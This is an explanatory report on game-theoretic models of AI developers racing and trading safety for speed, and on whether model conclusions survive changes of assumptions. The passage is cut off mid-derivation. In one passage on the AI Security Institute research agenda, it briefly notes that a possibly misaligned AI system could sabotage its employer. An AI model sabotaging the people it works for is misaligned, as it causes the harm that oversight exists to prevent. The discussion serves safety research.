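# Which conclusions of game-theoretic models of AI developers and AI systems survive a change of assumptions

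## Games, equilibria and the kinds of assumption a model makes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists use it to study auctions and price wars, political scientists use it to study arms races, and over the past decade researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. In some of their models, the players are companies or states racing to build a powerful AI system, and researchers study how much safety each will give up to get there first. *Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, is an early model of this kind, which later work has extended many times. Other models have a human and an AI system as players, and researchers use them to study whether the system will let the human correct it or switch it off.

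These models are small enough to prove results about, with a few equations and often two players who make one decision each. But every proof rests on both claims about the world and choices made to keep the algebra manageable, and the proof alone does not show which of them the conclusion needs. A result that holds only because a modeller picked a convenient curve is of little use to a government deciding whether AI companies should publish their capabilities. Changing the convenient assumptions and solving the model again shows which conclusions still hold.

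### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Take two equally able AI developers, A and B. Each runs either a careful programme or a hasty one. The payoff rule comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where two states race to build a dangerous technology. A player that wins the race and deploys safely gets 1. A disaster gives everyone 0. A player whose rival wins and deploys safely gets 1 − e, where e is enmity: at 0 the player is just as happy with the rival's success as with its own, and at 1 it finds that success as bad as a disaster. Write s for the safety level, the probability that a developer's system causes no disaster if that developer wins. A developer's expected payoff is then

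(own s × own chance of winning) + (1 − e) × (rival's s × rival's chance of winning).

Now some invented numbers. A careful programme has s = 1 and a hasty one s = 0.8. Developers who make the same choice each win half the time, while a hasty developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. With enmity at 1, the payoffs (A's first) are:

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.64 |
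| **A hasty** | 0.64, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. A's best response is haste whether B is careful (0.64 versus 0.50) or hasty (0.40 versus 0.20), so haste is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for both developers to be hasty. Each still wins half the time, as they would if both were careful, but their haste adds a 20% chance of disaster.

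If the enmity is lowered to 0.4, neither choice is dominant. Against a careful rival, care pays 0.80 and haste 0.76; against a hasty rival, care pays 0.58 and haste 0.64. Leaving aside equilibria in which the developers randomise, there are two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both are hasty. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. An equilibrium requires only that each developer's choice be best given the other's, so it predicts the outcome only when there is just one equilibrium.

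Real developers also know things that their rivals do not. The equilibrium concept for this case is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player follows a rule ("if my capability is this, I choose that") and each rule is a best response on average over everything the rival might privately know. Suppose each developer has a capability x, its ability before any safety choice, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ. Performance in the race is x − s, because safety work slows a developer down, and the better performer wins for certain. Suppose also that μ and e are both 1, and that B always chooses a safety level of half its capability, which leaves its performance at the other half. A developer A with capability 0.6 then wins if B's capability is below 2(0.6 − s), which has a probability of 2(0.6 − s), capped at 1. A's expected payoff is therefore s × 2(0.6 − s),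 which peaks at s = 0.3, half of A's own capability. The same calculation works for any capability, so the rule is a best response to itself. The general formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues reduces to this rule under these settings. More capable developers choose more safety because they can give up more performance and still compete.

### From performance to a chance of winning

The 80% in the first example was an assumption. In a full model, it comes from a contest success function, which converts the rivals' performances into each one's probability of winning. Two forms are common. In both, k₁ and k₂ are the two rivals' performances.

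In the difference form, also called logistic, player 1 wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), and only the gap between the performances matters. In the ratio form, often named after the economist Gordon Tullock, the probability is k₁ᵐ / (k₁ᵐ + k₂ᵐ), and only their quotient matters. With m = 1 the two can disagree badly:

| Performances | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
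| 2 against 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 20 against 10 | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 11 against 10 | 52% | 73% |

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, both sides have an equal chance. As m grows without limit, the leader's win approaches certainty, whichever form the modeller chose. In the careful-or-hasty game, haste gives a lead of 0.2, which yields an 80% chance of winning in a logistic contest with m at about 6.9. With m = 1, the same lead gives only a 55% chance, and care becomes the dominant strategy even at full enmity.

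*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, derives the two forms from different assumptions about luck. Adding a random term of a particular shape to each player's effort gives the difference form, while multiplying effort by a random term can give the ratio form. Adding bell-curve noise gives a third form, the probit. Economists' preferences among these forms seem to rest on mathematical convenience rather than anything about AI. They use the probit less, most likely because it has no simple formula, and Jia and colleagues attribute the ratio form's popularity to the fact that doubling everyone's effort leaves the odds unchanged, which simplifies the algebra.

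The choice of function that converts effort into a chance of winning can decide whether a model has a peaceful equilibrium. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) asked whether two rivals who pay for effort to win a prize might both spend nothing. Under the ratio form they never will, because if both spend zero they have equal odds, and the smallest expenditure by one of them raises its chance from 50% to 100%. Under the difference form, with a prize worth 100 and decisiveness at 0.04, the first unit of effort adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth 1 and costs 1. Later units add less, so peace is an equilibrium. In some cases the difference form also has an equilibrium in which one side surrenders. When one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, Hirshleifer finds that the first spends about 66 while the second spends nothing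 and still wins about 7% of the time.

### Three kinds of assumption

A contest function is one of many assumptions in a race model, and these assumptions serve different purposes. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) sorts the assumptions of economic models into three kinds, and the race models contain all three.

A substantive assumption states the causal mechanism that the model is about, such as "safety work slows a developer down". The modeller means it to be true, and if it is false, the model is about a mechanism that does not exist.

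An idealising assumption leaves out something the modeller knows to matter, to isolate the main mechanism. In their basic model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let only the winner deploy the technology, although a loser's tests can go wrong too. They later drop this restriction, so the loser's safety level also affects the overall risk. In the version where neither side knows any capabilities, their formula implies that with enmity at 0.9 and equal weight on winner and loser, safety falls to 55% of its earlier level (or by less if it started at its ceiling of 1). It falls because each side now captures less of the benefit of its own caution.

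A tractability assumption is made only so that the model can be solved. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that capabilities are distributed uniformly between 0 and μ, and say that they do so for simplicity. Nobody believes this of real states or companies, but the true distribution is unknown, so a critic can usually only replace the assumption with another false one.

A single equation can contain two kinds of assumption. "Performance equals x − s" makes the substantive claim that more safety means lower performance. It also assumes a functional form, the particular equation chosen for a relation when the theory fixes only its direction. Here the form is a straight line, so each extra unit of safety lowers performance by exactly one unit. Kuorikoski and colleagues describe the natural check, which is to replace the straight line with any curve that slopes the same way. If the conclusion still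 follows, it does not depend on the line being straight.

The careful-or-hasty game limits developers to two safety levels for convenience, but this simplification can change the equilibrium. If the developers are still equally able and the contest is still logistic with m at 6.9, but each can choose any safety level s from 0 to 1, setting the gain from a little more safety equal to the loss from a lower chance of winning gives an equilibrium at s = 2/(e × m), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. This is a maximum, because a developer gains by adding safety below that level and by reducing it above. With enmity (e) at 0.4, the formula gives 0.72. Two fully careful developers are no longer in equilibrium, because either can now lower s from 1 to 0.95, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 59% and its payoff from 0.80 to 0.805.

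If a conclusion fails when a substantive assumption changes, the modeller has learned which mechanism produces it, whereas a conclusion that fails when a tractability assumption changes was probably an artefact. Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that an assumption can change category, as with the contest function. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the difference form partly because they think the size of the gap drives behaviour in technology races, and Hirshleifer thought it suited conflicts with imperfect information and places of refuge. To the extent that they are right, the difference form is a substantive assumption as well as a convenient one.

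### Three kinds of test, and what counts as surviving

*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) distinguishes three ways to test a model's result, using an ecological finding about how a general poison affects predators and their prey. A parameter test changes the numbers and keeps the equations, as when m went from 6.9 to 1 above. A structural test changes what causes what, for example by letting the loser deploy. Another structural change is to have developers choose their speed over time instead of making a single choice of safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes such a model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that keeps rising. A representational test changes the kind of mathematics, for instance from equations for whole populations to a simulation of individual animals.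 *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) notes that results that pass this last test are hard to find, and that its main use may be the failures, which expose assumptions that everyone had overlooked.

Swapping one contest function for another doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories. Houkes and colleagues classify most replacements of tractability assumptions as structural tests, even where the causal story stays the same. The modeller also has to redefine performance, because x − s can be negative and the ratio form makes no sense for negative numbers. Suppose performance is 1 − s, the amount of safety a developer gives up. Under the ratio form, two fully safe developers are never in equilibrium if there is any enmity, because either could win for certain by giving up the slightest amount of safety. Under the difference form, they are in equilibrium whenever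 e × m is at most 2.

A model's equilibrium concept can also be changed. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks outside researchers to study how robust safety proposals are to different equilibrium concepts and modelling assumptions. A version posted on a research forum, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), ties the agenda to the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. AISI asks, for example, whether concepts built for human players suit AI systems that can make binding commitments by showing one another their code, and how to model systems with limited computing power. It also highlights a 2015 theorem by Carroll on the best contract for an employer who does not know everything a worker might do. The theorem assumes that no action available to the worker, such as sabotage, could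 severely harm the employer. That may be a fair idealisation for a human employee, but for a possibly misaligned AI system it excludes the harm that safety proposals are meant to prevent.

A conclusion is robust if it still follows when other reasonable choices replace the tractability assumptions and functional forms. Philosophers dispute whether such robustness is evidence about the world, but we first need to clarify what "still follows" means, since it has weaker and stronger readings.

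A conclusion survives in the weakest sense if the direction of the effect stays the same. More enmity reduces safety or leaves it unchanged in the two-item game, in the version with a continuous choice, and in all three information settings that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine. A policymaker choosing between measures also needs the ranking of policies to stay the same, and rankings change more easily. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy about capabilities is safer than openness when m is above roughly 6 and less safe when m is lower.

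The most demanding standard is that an effect stays the same size when the assumptions change, and small models seldom meet it. With enmity at 1 and m at 6.9, the risk of disaster is 20% in the two-item game and 71% in the continuous version, which has the same payoffs and the same contest. Part of the problem is that the models use quantities no one has measured. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that μ in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model captures how hard the technology is to develop relative to how hard it is to make fully safe, and there is no measurement of that. Some recent work still aims to estimate sizes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and offers as its contribution a breakdown of the incentive to race, with a magnitude for each part. Those magnitudes depend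 on the calibration and the functional forms in a way that the claim "competition reduces safety" may not.

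## What it shows when different models agree

Suppose five race models, each with a different contest function, all imply that some policy makes disasters less likely. Each model contains assumptions that everyone knows to be false, and nobody has compared any of them with data. Their agreement does not obviously give a government any reason to adopt the policy.

The biologist Richard Levins faced this problem in the 1960s with models of animal and plant populations, and concluded that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt later connected the idea to laboratory practice. Scientists believe in molecules partly because several unrelated ways of measuring Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, give the same figure. Each method has its own flaws, so they would be very unlikely to give the same figure if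 it corresponded to nothing.

### The argument from independent falsehoods

Kuorikoski and colleagues carry this reasoning over to economic models, where researchers vary the assumptions instead of the measuring instruments. A result has derivational robustness if modellers can derive it from different sets of assumptions. The argument that this should raise our confidence has three premises and a conclusion:

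1. Modellers have better grounds for believing the substantive assumptions, which describe the mechanism, than the tractability assumptions, which only make the model solvable.
2. The result follows from the substantive assumptions together with one set of tractability assumptions, and it still follows when modellers replace that set with others.
3. The tractability assumptions are false in different ways. If one of them distorts the result, nobody has a reason to expect that another distorts it in the same way.
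4. The result therefore probably comes from the shared substantive assumptions, and anyone who believes those should become more confident in the result.

Their example is a model by the economist Paul Krugman of why manufacturing gathers in one region. Firms move towards customers, and workers, who are also customers, move towards firms. Krugman found that industry clusters when large factories are much cheaper to run than small ones, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. To keep the model solvable, he assumed that a fraction of the goods melts on the way, like an iceberg. Ottaviano and colleagues later assumed that transport costs are linear, changed the equation for consumers' preferences as well, and reached the same main results. Neither transport assumption is realistic, but both models include the true claim that moving goods costs money.

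An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose a modeller thinks it 50% likely that the mechanism really produces the result, and that if it does not, each set of convenient assumptions has a 30% chance of producing the result by accident. One successful derivation raises the modeller's confidence to 77%. Three raise it to 97% if the accidents are independent, but only to 77% if all three sets share the same flaw. Strictly speaking, whether a result follows from some assumptions is a matter of logic and has no probability, so Kuorikoski and colleagues treat such probabilities as the modeller's own uncertainty before working out the answer.

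### Objections to the argument

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that the models' false assumptions are not independent. Modellers take them from the same set of modelling tools and may choose the ones that yield the theorem they want. A shared framework can also be enough to make models agree. Wimsatt found, for example, that many models in evolutionary biology implied that natural selection between groups has no effect, but only because they all shared a hidden assumption that ruled out such an effect.

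Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that models can share any number of assumptions if those assumptions are realistic. A model in which goods melt in transit and one in which transport costs rise in a straight line with distance both make transport more expensive over longer distances, which is realistic. Only the false assumptions, that goods melt and that costs rise in a straight line, have to be independent. They answer the worry that modellers choose convenient false assumptions by pointing out that rivals have an incentive to show that a result is fragile, but they admit that they do not know which way the bias runs. They partly accept the worry about shared frameworks.

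The reply works as a defence of the method, but a particular group of models can still fail the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, solve their race model under three assumptions about what the rivals know. All three versions use the same payoff rule and linear trade-off between safety and performance, so their agreement cannot show that the results would hold without those two assumptions.

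Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also object that modellers only try a few alternatives. They cite Horn's model of how tree species replace one another in a forest. Horn tested the model without the false assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but kept other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova think agreement between models supports a claim about causes only after modellers have dealt with every false assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one check is not enough, but answer that no model could meet this standard. By the same logic, they argue, a model with a slightly wrong gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They think confidence comes in degrees and grows as more researchers vary more assumptions.

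In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen raise a related objection that this reply does not answer. Comparing the models in a family cannot make the family itself more credible. For example, suppose that every model in a family has weights joined by springs sliding on a frictionless surface. A researcher can try every spring stiffness and find the same behaviour each time, but this gives no reason to think that friction is negligible. If the researcher sets no limits on the family, the agreement may only reflect which models they happened to try.

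The argument also requires that modellers can replace a tractability assumption without disturbing the rest of the model. Lisciandra (2015) argues in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling* that this can be difficult in practice. Ottaviano and colleagues changed the transport costs and the preferences together, and the new preferences also changed how demand responds to prices. If a result survives a joint change like this, both old assumptions look harmless, unless two distortions happened to cancel out. If the result fails, nobody can tell which replacement made it fail. Race models have the same problem, because replacing the difference form of the contest with the ratio form also requires redefining performance.

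Fuller (2025) argues in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?* that tractability assumptions raise different kinds of worries, so no single method can settle them all. Kuorikoski and colleagues conceded in 2010 that for many of these assumptions it is unclear what a more realistic replacement would be.

The most general objection is that comparing models adds no data. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober had earlier suggested that a robust result may reflect something the models share rather than something about the world. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that the comparison supplies no new observations. But someone who already has evidence for some of a model's assumptions has more reason to believe the result after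 learning that it depends only on those assumptions.

The revenue equivalence theorem in auction theory states that, under certain conditions, different kinds of auction earn the seller the same amount on average. The theorem survives many changes of assumption, but it fails if the bidders' valuations are not independent. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova use this example to argue against robustness analysis. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that the analysis succeeded, because it revealed that the theorem depends on an assumption known to be false. Their argument is stronger, but the claim it defends is modest. A robust result shows only that the effect follows if the mechanism works as described, and evidence that the mechanism exists has to come from elsewhere.

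### Proving the direction of an effect

If a modeller can prove a result for every alternative at once, it doesn't matter how few anyone has tried. Kuorikoski and colleagues regard such proofs as exceptions, but economists have a general theory for one common type of question. Comparative statics is the study of how the best choice, or the equilibrium, changes when some condition changes. Monotone comparative statics covers only the direction of the change.

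Take a bakery that sells every loaf at the market price and chooses how many to bake each day. In one version of the model, baking q loaves costs q²/200, so each loaf costs a little more than the last. In the other, each loaf costs 1, one oven can bake up to 200 loaves, and renting a second oven with the same capacity costs 250. The most profitable numbers of loaves are:

| | Price of 2 | Price of 3 |
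|---|---|---|
| **Smoothly rising cost** | 200 | 300 |
| **Second oven** | 200 | 400 |

The bakery bakes more at the higher price in both versions, although the size of the increase differs. No other cost curve would make it bake less. Suppose that at a price of 2, baking 200 loaves is more profitable than baking any smaller number. When the price rises by 1, the profit from 200 loaves goes up by 200, while the profit from any smaller number goes up by less. So 200 loaves still beats every smaller number, and the bakery doesn't cut production. The proof doesn't require costs to follow a straight line or a smooth curve, or profit to be concave (rising ever more slowly and then falling), which it isn't in the version with a second oven.

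The proof does need a cross-effect with the right sign. Let the payoff from choice x under condition t be f(x, t). If a higher t raises the gain from moving to a higher x, a higher t never lowers the best choice, provided there is only one best choice at each t. For smooth functions, the condition on the gain is that the cross-derivative ∂²f/∂x∂t is positive. In the bakery it equals 1, because each extra loaf brings in 1 more when the price rises by 1. The cost curve does not affect it, because costs do not depend on the price.

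An even weaker condition, single crossing, is enough. If a higher choice is at least as good as a lower one, it must remain so as t rises, and if it is strictly better, it must remain strictly better. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices to move in one direction. With a single choice variable, this condition reduces to single crossing. If single crossing fails, the best choice from some menu of options can move the wrong way. Quah and Strulovici, in the later *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, give a weaker condition that covers some problems in which single crossing fails, such as deciding when to stop a process.

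The sign of the cross-effect is usually an empirical question. Suppose bread becomes more expensive because flour does, and each rise of 1 in the price of a loaf comes with a rise of 1.20 in the cost of making it. The cross-effect is now −0.20 and the bakery never bakes more. To predict which way production will move, a modeller needs to find out about flour prices but doesn't need to know the exact shape of the cost curve. For an AI race, the corresponding question is whether enmity lowers what a developer gains from extra safety.

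*Comparing Optima* (Milgrom 1994) uses this kind of reasoning to show when a simplified model is good enough. Where a choice trades benefits against costs, many conclusions about whether the chosen amount rises or falls hold in general if they hold under simplifying assumptions about the benefits. For example, if a conclusion about how much a cautious investor invests holds for every straight line of expected returns, and not just for one convenient line, it also holds for any curve. Roughly, this is because choosing the best option means comparing options in pairs, and a straight line can pass through the returns of any two options.

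Models that include uncertainty also need assumptions about probabilities, such as the uniform distribution of capabilities in the race models. *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (1998) identifies the minimum a modeller must assume about payoffs and probability distributions together, and describes a trade-off between the two sets of assumptions.

Games are harder because the other players respond. *Comparing Equilibria* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) extends the method to equilibria, including cases where there are several, and formally describes which assumptions are critical to a conclusion. For example, two shops on a street might draw customers for each other, so that each wants to close later if the other does. A tax cut on evening sales makes each shop want to close later, whatever the other does. If there are several equilibria, closing times in the earliest and latest ones get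 later or stay the same, but closing times in an equilibrium between them can get earlier. If the shops instead compete for the same customers, one shop's longer hours may lead the other to close earlier, so the direct effect of the tax cut no longer determines whether each shop closes later.

### Small changes in what players believe about each other

Almost every game-theoretic model assumes that some facts are common knowledge, meaning that the players know them, know that the others know them, and so on. Changing a model's functional forms leaves this assumption in place. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) show in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that the assumption can determine what a model predicts.

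One of their examples adapts a game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each decide whether to attack. A player who attacks gets θ if the other also attacks and θ − 1 if not, and a player who holds back gets 0. If θ is 0.4 and this is common knowledge, attacking is worthwhile only if a player thinks the other is more than 60% likely to attack. The game then has two equilibria without randomising, one where both attack and one where both hold back.

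Now suppose that θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and that only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically replies, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of going astray, which ends the exchange. The players then reason as follows:

- If θ is −0.4, player 1 holds back, because attacking loses money whatever player 2 does.
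- If player 2 receives nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4 and that player 1 is holding back. Player 2 therefore holds back too.
- If player 1 sends a message and gets no reply, there is a two-thirds chance that the message never arrived. Player 2 is then at most one-third likely to attack, so player 1 holds back even though θ is 0.4.

The same reasoning applies after every further message. Both players hold back even after a hundred messages, when both know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. But if the alternative value of θ is 1.2 instead of −0.4, attacking is always best at that value, and the same reasoning leads both players to attack. Their choice therefore depends on a value of θ that both have ruled out, and that matters only for what they believe about each other's beliefs many levels up.

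Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this happens in a wide class of games. A choice is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of every choice that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining choices. If a player has several rationalizable choices, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable choice. A modeller therefore cannot robustly select one equilibrium by adding a rule such as "the players will choose the equilibrium that is best for both". Only predictions that hold for every rationalizable choice survive these small changes in beliefs.

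This warning does not apply when each player has only one rationalizable choice, because small changes in beliefs then make no difference. In the careful-or-hasty game with enmity at 1, haste is dominant, so the prediction survives such changes. With enmity at 0.4, both choices are rationalizable, so it may not. The warning also applies to some games with a single equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to randomise, but both choices are rationalizable for each player.

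The theorem also requires each choice to be dominant in some situation the model allows. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that this means dropping essentially all common knowledge about payoffs, which is too demanding a test in many settings. In the careful-or-hasty game, care is dominant when enmity is 0 and haste is dominant when it is 1, so the game meets the requirement if enmity could be anything from 0 to 1. If it were common knowledge that enmity lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and that the rest of the game is as described, neither choice could be dominant and the theorem would not apply, even though the game would still have two equilibria.

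Which conclusions survive also depends on which changes in beliefs count as small. In the message game, the alternative value of θ starts with a 50% chance, which is not a small change if the players really started from those odds. Kajii and Morris treat two models as close only if their starting probabilities are close. By that standard, when θ is 0.4, a nearby model can select holding back, but none can select attacking. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this approach where there really is an earlier stage with known odds. Their own result is for players who have beliefs about each other but no agreed starting point, which seems to describe rival AI developers better.

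Repeating the game does not remove the difficulty. Weinstein and Yildiz prove in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* that, in repeated games, a suitable change in beliefs can make any feasible payoffs the only rationalizable result, as long as each player gets at least what that player can guarantee alone.

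## Does rivalry make developers less careful?

AI developers in a race can often go faster by testing less, and they are probably more tempted to do so the more they would hate to see a rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much rivalry reduces safety and what the size of the reduction depends on. It appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute three years before the journal version.

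### The model and its three solutions

In the model, n developers race to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability x, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Its score is x − s, and the developer with the highest score always wins. The payoffs are the same as in the careful-or-hasty game, and every developer has the same enmity e towards every other. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe developers who prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

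They solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the simplest, nobody knows any capability, including their own. That may sound odd, but they think it is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know what staff and money they have but not how hard the problem is. Since all developers know the same things, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

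- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/μ.
- Its system is less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1. Larger changes in either direction also lower the developer's payoff, so this safety level maximizes it. With two developers, μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.9, each chooses a safety level of 0.56.

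Now suppose each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With two developers, we can look for an equilibrium in which safety is x/K for some number K. Scores then rise with capability, so a developer wins whenever its rival is less capable, which has probability x/μ. Cutting safety by ε lowers its payoff by ε in those cases. The cut also lets it beat a rival that is more capable by up to ε/(1 − 1/K), and each such win raises its payoff by es. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives K = 1 + e. With n developers, safety is x/(en − e + 1).

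If everyone knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best developer and the runner-up matters. To beat a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gives up as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level. The runner-up's own safety is (1 − e)Δ/e, which gives it the same score as the leader and so stops the leader from being any more careful. (The model has to assume that the leader wins such ties.)

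Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster. Each formula changes at the value of μ where some winners begin to choose full safety.

| What developers know | Winner's safety | Formula changes at | Risk for lower μ | Risk for higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | μ = en | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 |
| Own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | μ = en − e + 1 | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
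| Every capability | Δ/e | μ = e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

For two developers and μ at 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What developers know | e = 0.01 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Own capability | 34% | 56% | 67% |
| Every capability | 1% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity between developers either raises the risk or leaves it at zero, regardless of what they know. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects would make a race safer. Their conclusions about the number of developers and how much developers should know depend on other parts of the model.

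### The cliff

The table shows a surprisingly high one-in-three chance of disaster when enmity is 0.01 and each developer knows only its own capability, even though developers at that level of enmity hardly mind who wins. A developer with capability x chooses safety x/1.01, so every score lies between 0 and 0.01. If a developer with capability 0.5 raised its safety by just 0.01, its score would fall below everyone else's. It doesn't add that safety because it would then lose to any rival, including one with almost no safety.

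The rule that the highest score always wins produces this effect, which is even stronger when rivals are equally capable and know it. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.6 and enmity is 0.9. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.33. If one cuts its safety to 0.599, it wins every time and its expected payoff rises to 0.599. The other then has the same reason to go slightly lower. This is true at any safety level above zero, so the only equilibrium is zero safety, even when enmity is only 0.01. The model therefore implies that in the closest races, lowering enmity does not increase safety unless enmity disappears completely.

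The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes this jump in payoffs as a cliff. In its opening model, two developers with equal resources divide them between capability and safety, and whoever spends more on capability wins. The loser can always gain by spending slightly more than the winner, which leads to a race to the bottom because each developer accepts an infinitesimal loss for a finite gain. According to the post, the result is the same even if the loser values a rival's safe system more than a disaster.

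An all-pay auction is a contest in which the highest effort wins for certain and no one gets their effort back. Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, observed that much of the earlier literature had studied outcomes that were either infinitely sensitive to effort or fairly insensitive to it, and they built a family of contests that covers every level of sensitivity in between. The logistic contest allows the same comparison because its decisiveness, m, can take any value. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that as m grows without limit, equilibrium safety in a race with known capabilities approaches the Armstrong solution.

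Real AI races probably don't have a true cliff. According to the post, a developer who spends less on capability can still win by luck, and nobody can move a millionth of a researcher's effort from safety to capability. A commenter adds that a company can earn a lot without being first to market. This bears on enmity rather than the cliff, because it makes losing less bad without making the winner less certain.

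### When a cut in safety pays

The post then replaces the cliff with any smooth relation between effort and the chance of winning. Let p be a developer's chance of winning, s its own safety and s′ its rival's. In the notation used so far, its expected payoff is ps + (1 − p)(1 − e)s′. The post shows that shifting resources from safety to capability pays if

(percentage loss of own safety) ÷ (percentage gain in the chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)s′/s.

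The right-hand side is how much worse losing is than winning, as a share of what winning is worth. If the rivals are equally safe, it equals the enmity, e. Suppose both have a safety level of 0.80 and an even chance of winning, and one could raise its chance to 55% by cutting its safety to 0.76. In relative terms, its safety would fall by 5% and its chance of winning would rise by 10%, so the left-hand side is 0.5. The cut raises its payoff from 0.560 to 0.562 if enmity is 0.6, but lowers it from 0.640 to 0.634 if enmity is 0.4.

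If the rival is much more careful, the right-hand side can be negative. A developer with safety of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 would rather lose to a rival with safety of 0.9, because losing is worth 0.45 to it and winning only 0.4. It should move resources back to safety, no matter how the contest works.

A reckless rival can make cutting safety worthwhile even for a developer with no enmity. The post considers a developer whose rival is ahead because it neglects safety. As the developer copies the rival, its chance of winning rises linearly to 50% and its safety falls linearly to the rival's level. Under these assumptions, a developer who doesn't mind who wins should cut safety if its chance of winning is below 25%. The post originally got this condition wrong because it used the probability of a safe system in place of the probability of winning. A commenter pointed out the error, and the post's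 author agreed.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of winning the race against one rival. If it wins, the probability of avoiding disaster is 0.9, which is its safety level. The rival's safety level is 0.3, so the overall chance of avoiding disaster is 36%. If the developer cuts its safety level to 0.675 and this raises its chance of winning to 25%, the overall chance of avoiding disaster rises to 39%. Further cuts make things worse. So cutting safety does not prove that a developer is hostile, and in this case it lowers the overall risk. But the argument is convenient for any developer that thinks its rivals are reckless, and it works only if they are reckless and the cut improves the developer's chance of winning as much as assumed.

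Another commenter objects that the main incentive to neglect safety is the money and staff that slightly stronger AI brings in now, not a final race. The commenter suggests that a better model might have hundreds of rounds, in which each developer's resources depend on its past investment in capability. Removing the cliff from a one-shot race does not address this case, which the post's author agrees is important.

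### Enmity and the best response

The post's inequality suggests that more enmity always makes cutting safety more attractive, and a general proof confirms it. The proof and the comparisons of equal rivals below are this report's own, not the papers'. The proof uses the same method as the bakery example, where a higher price never led to fewer loaves.

Take any two safety levels a developer might choose, H (higher) and L (lower), and let p_H and p_L be its chances of winning with each. Since safety slows it down, p_L is at least as large as p_H. The advantage of choosing H over L is

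(p_H × H − p_L × L) + (1 − e)s′(p_L − p_H).

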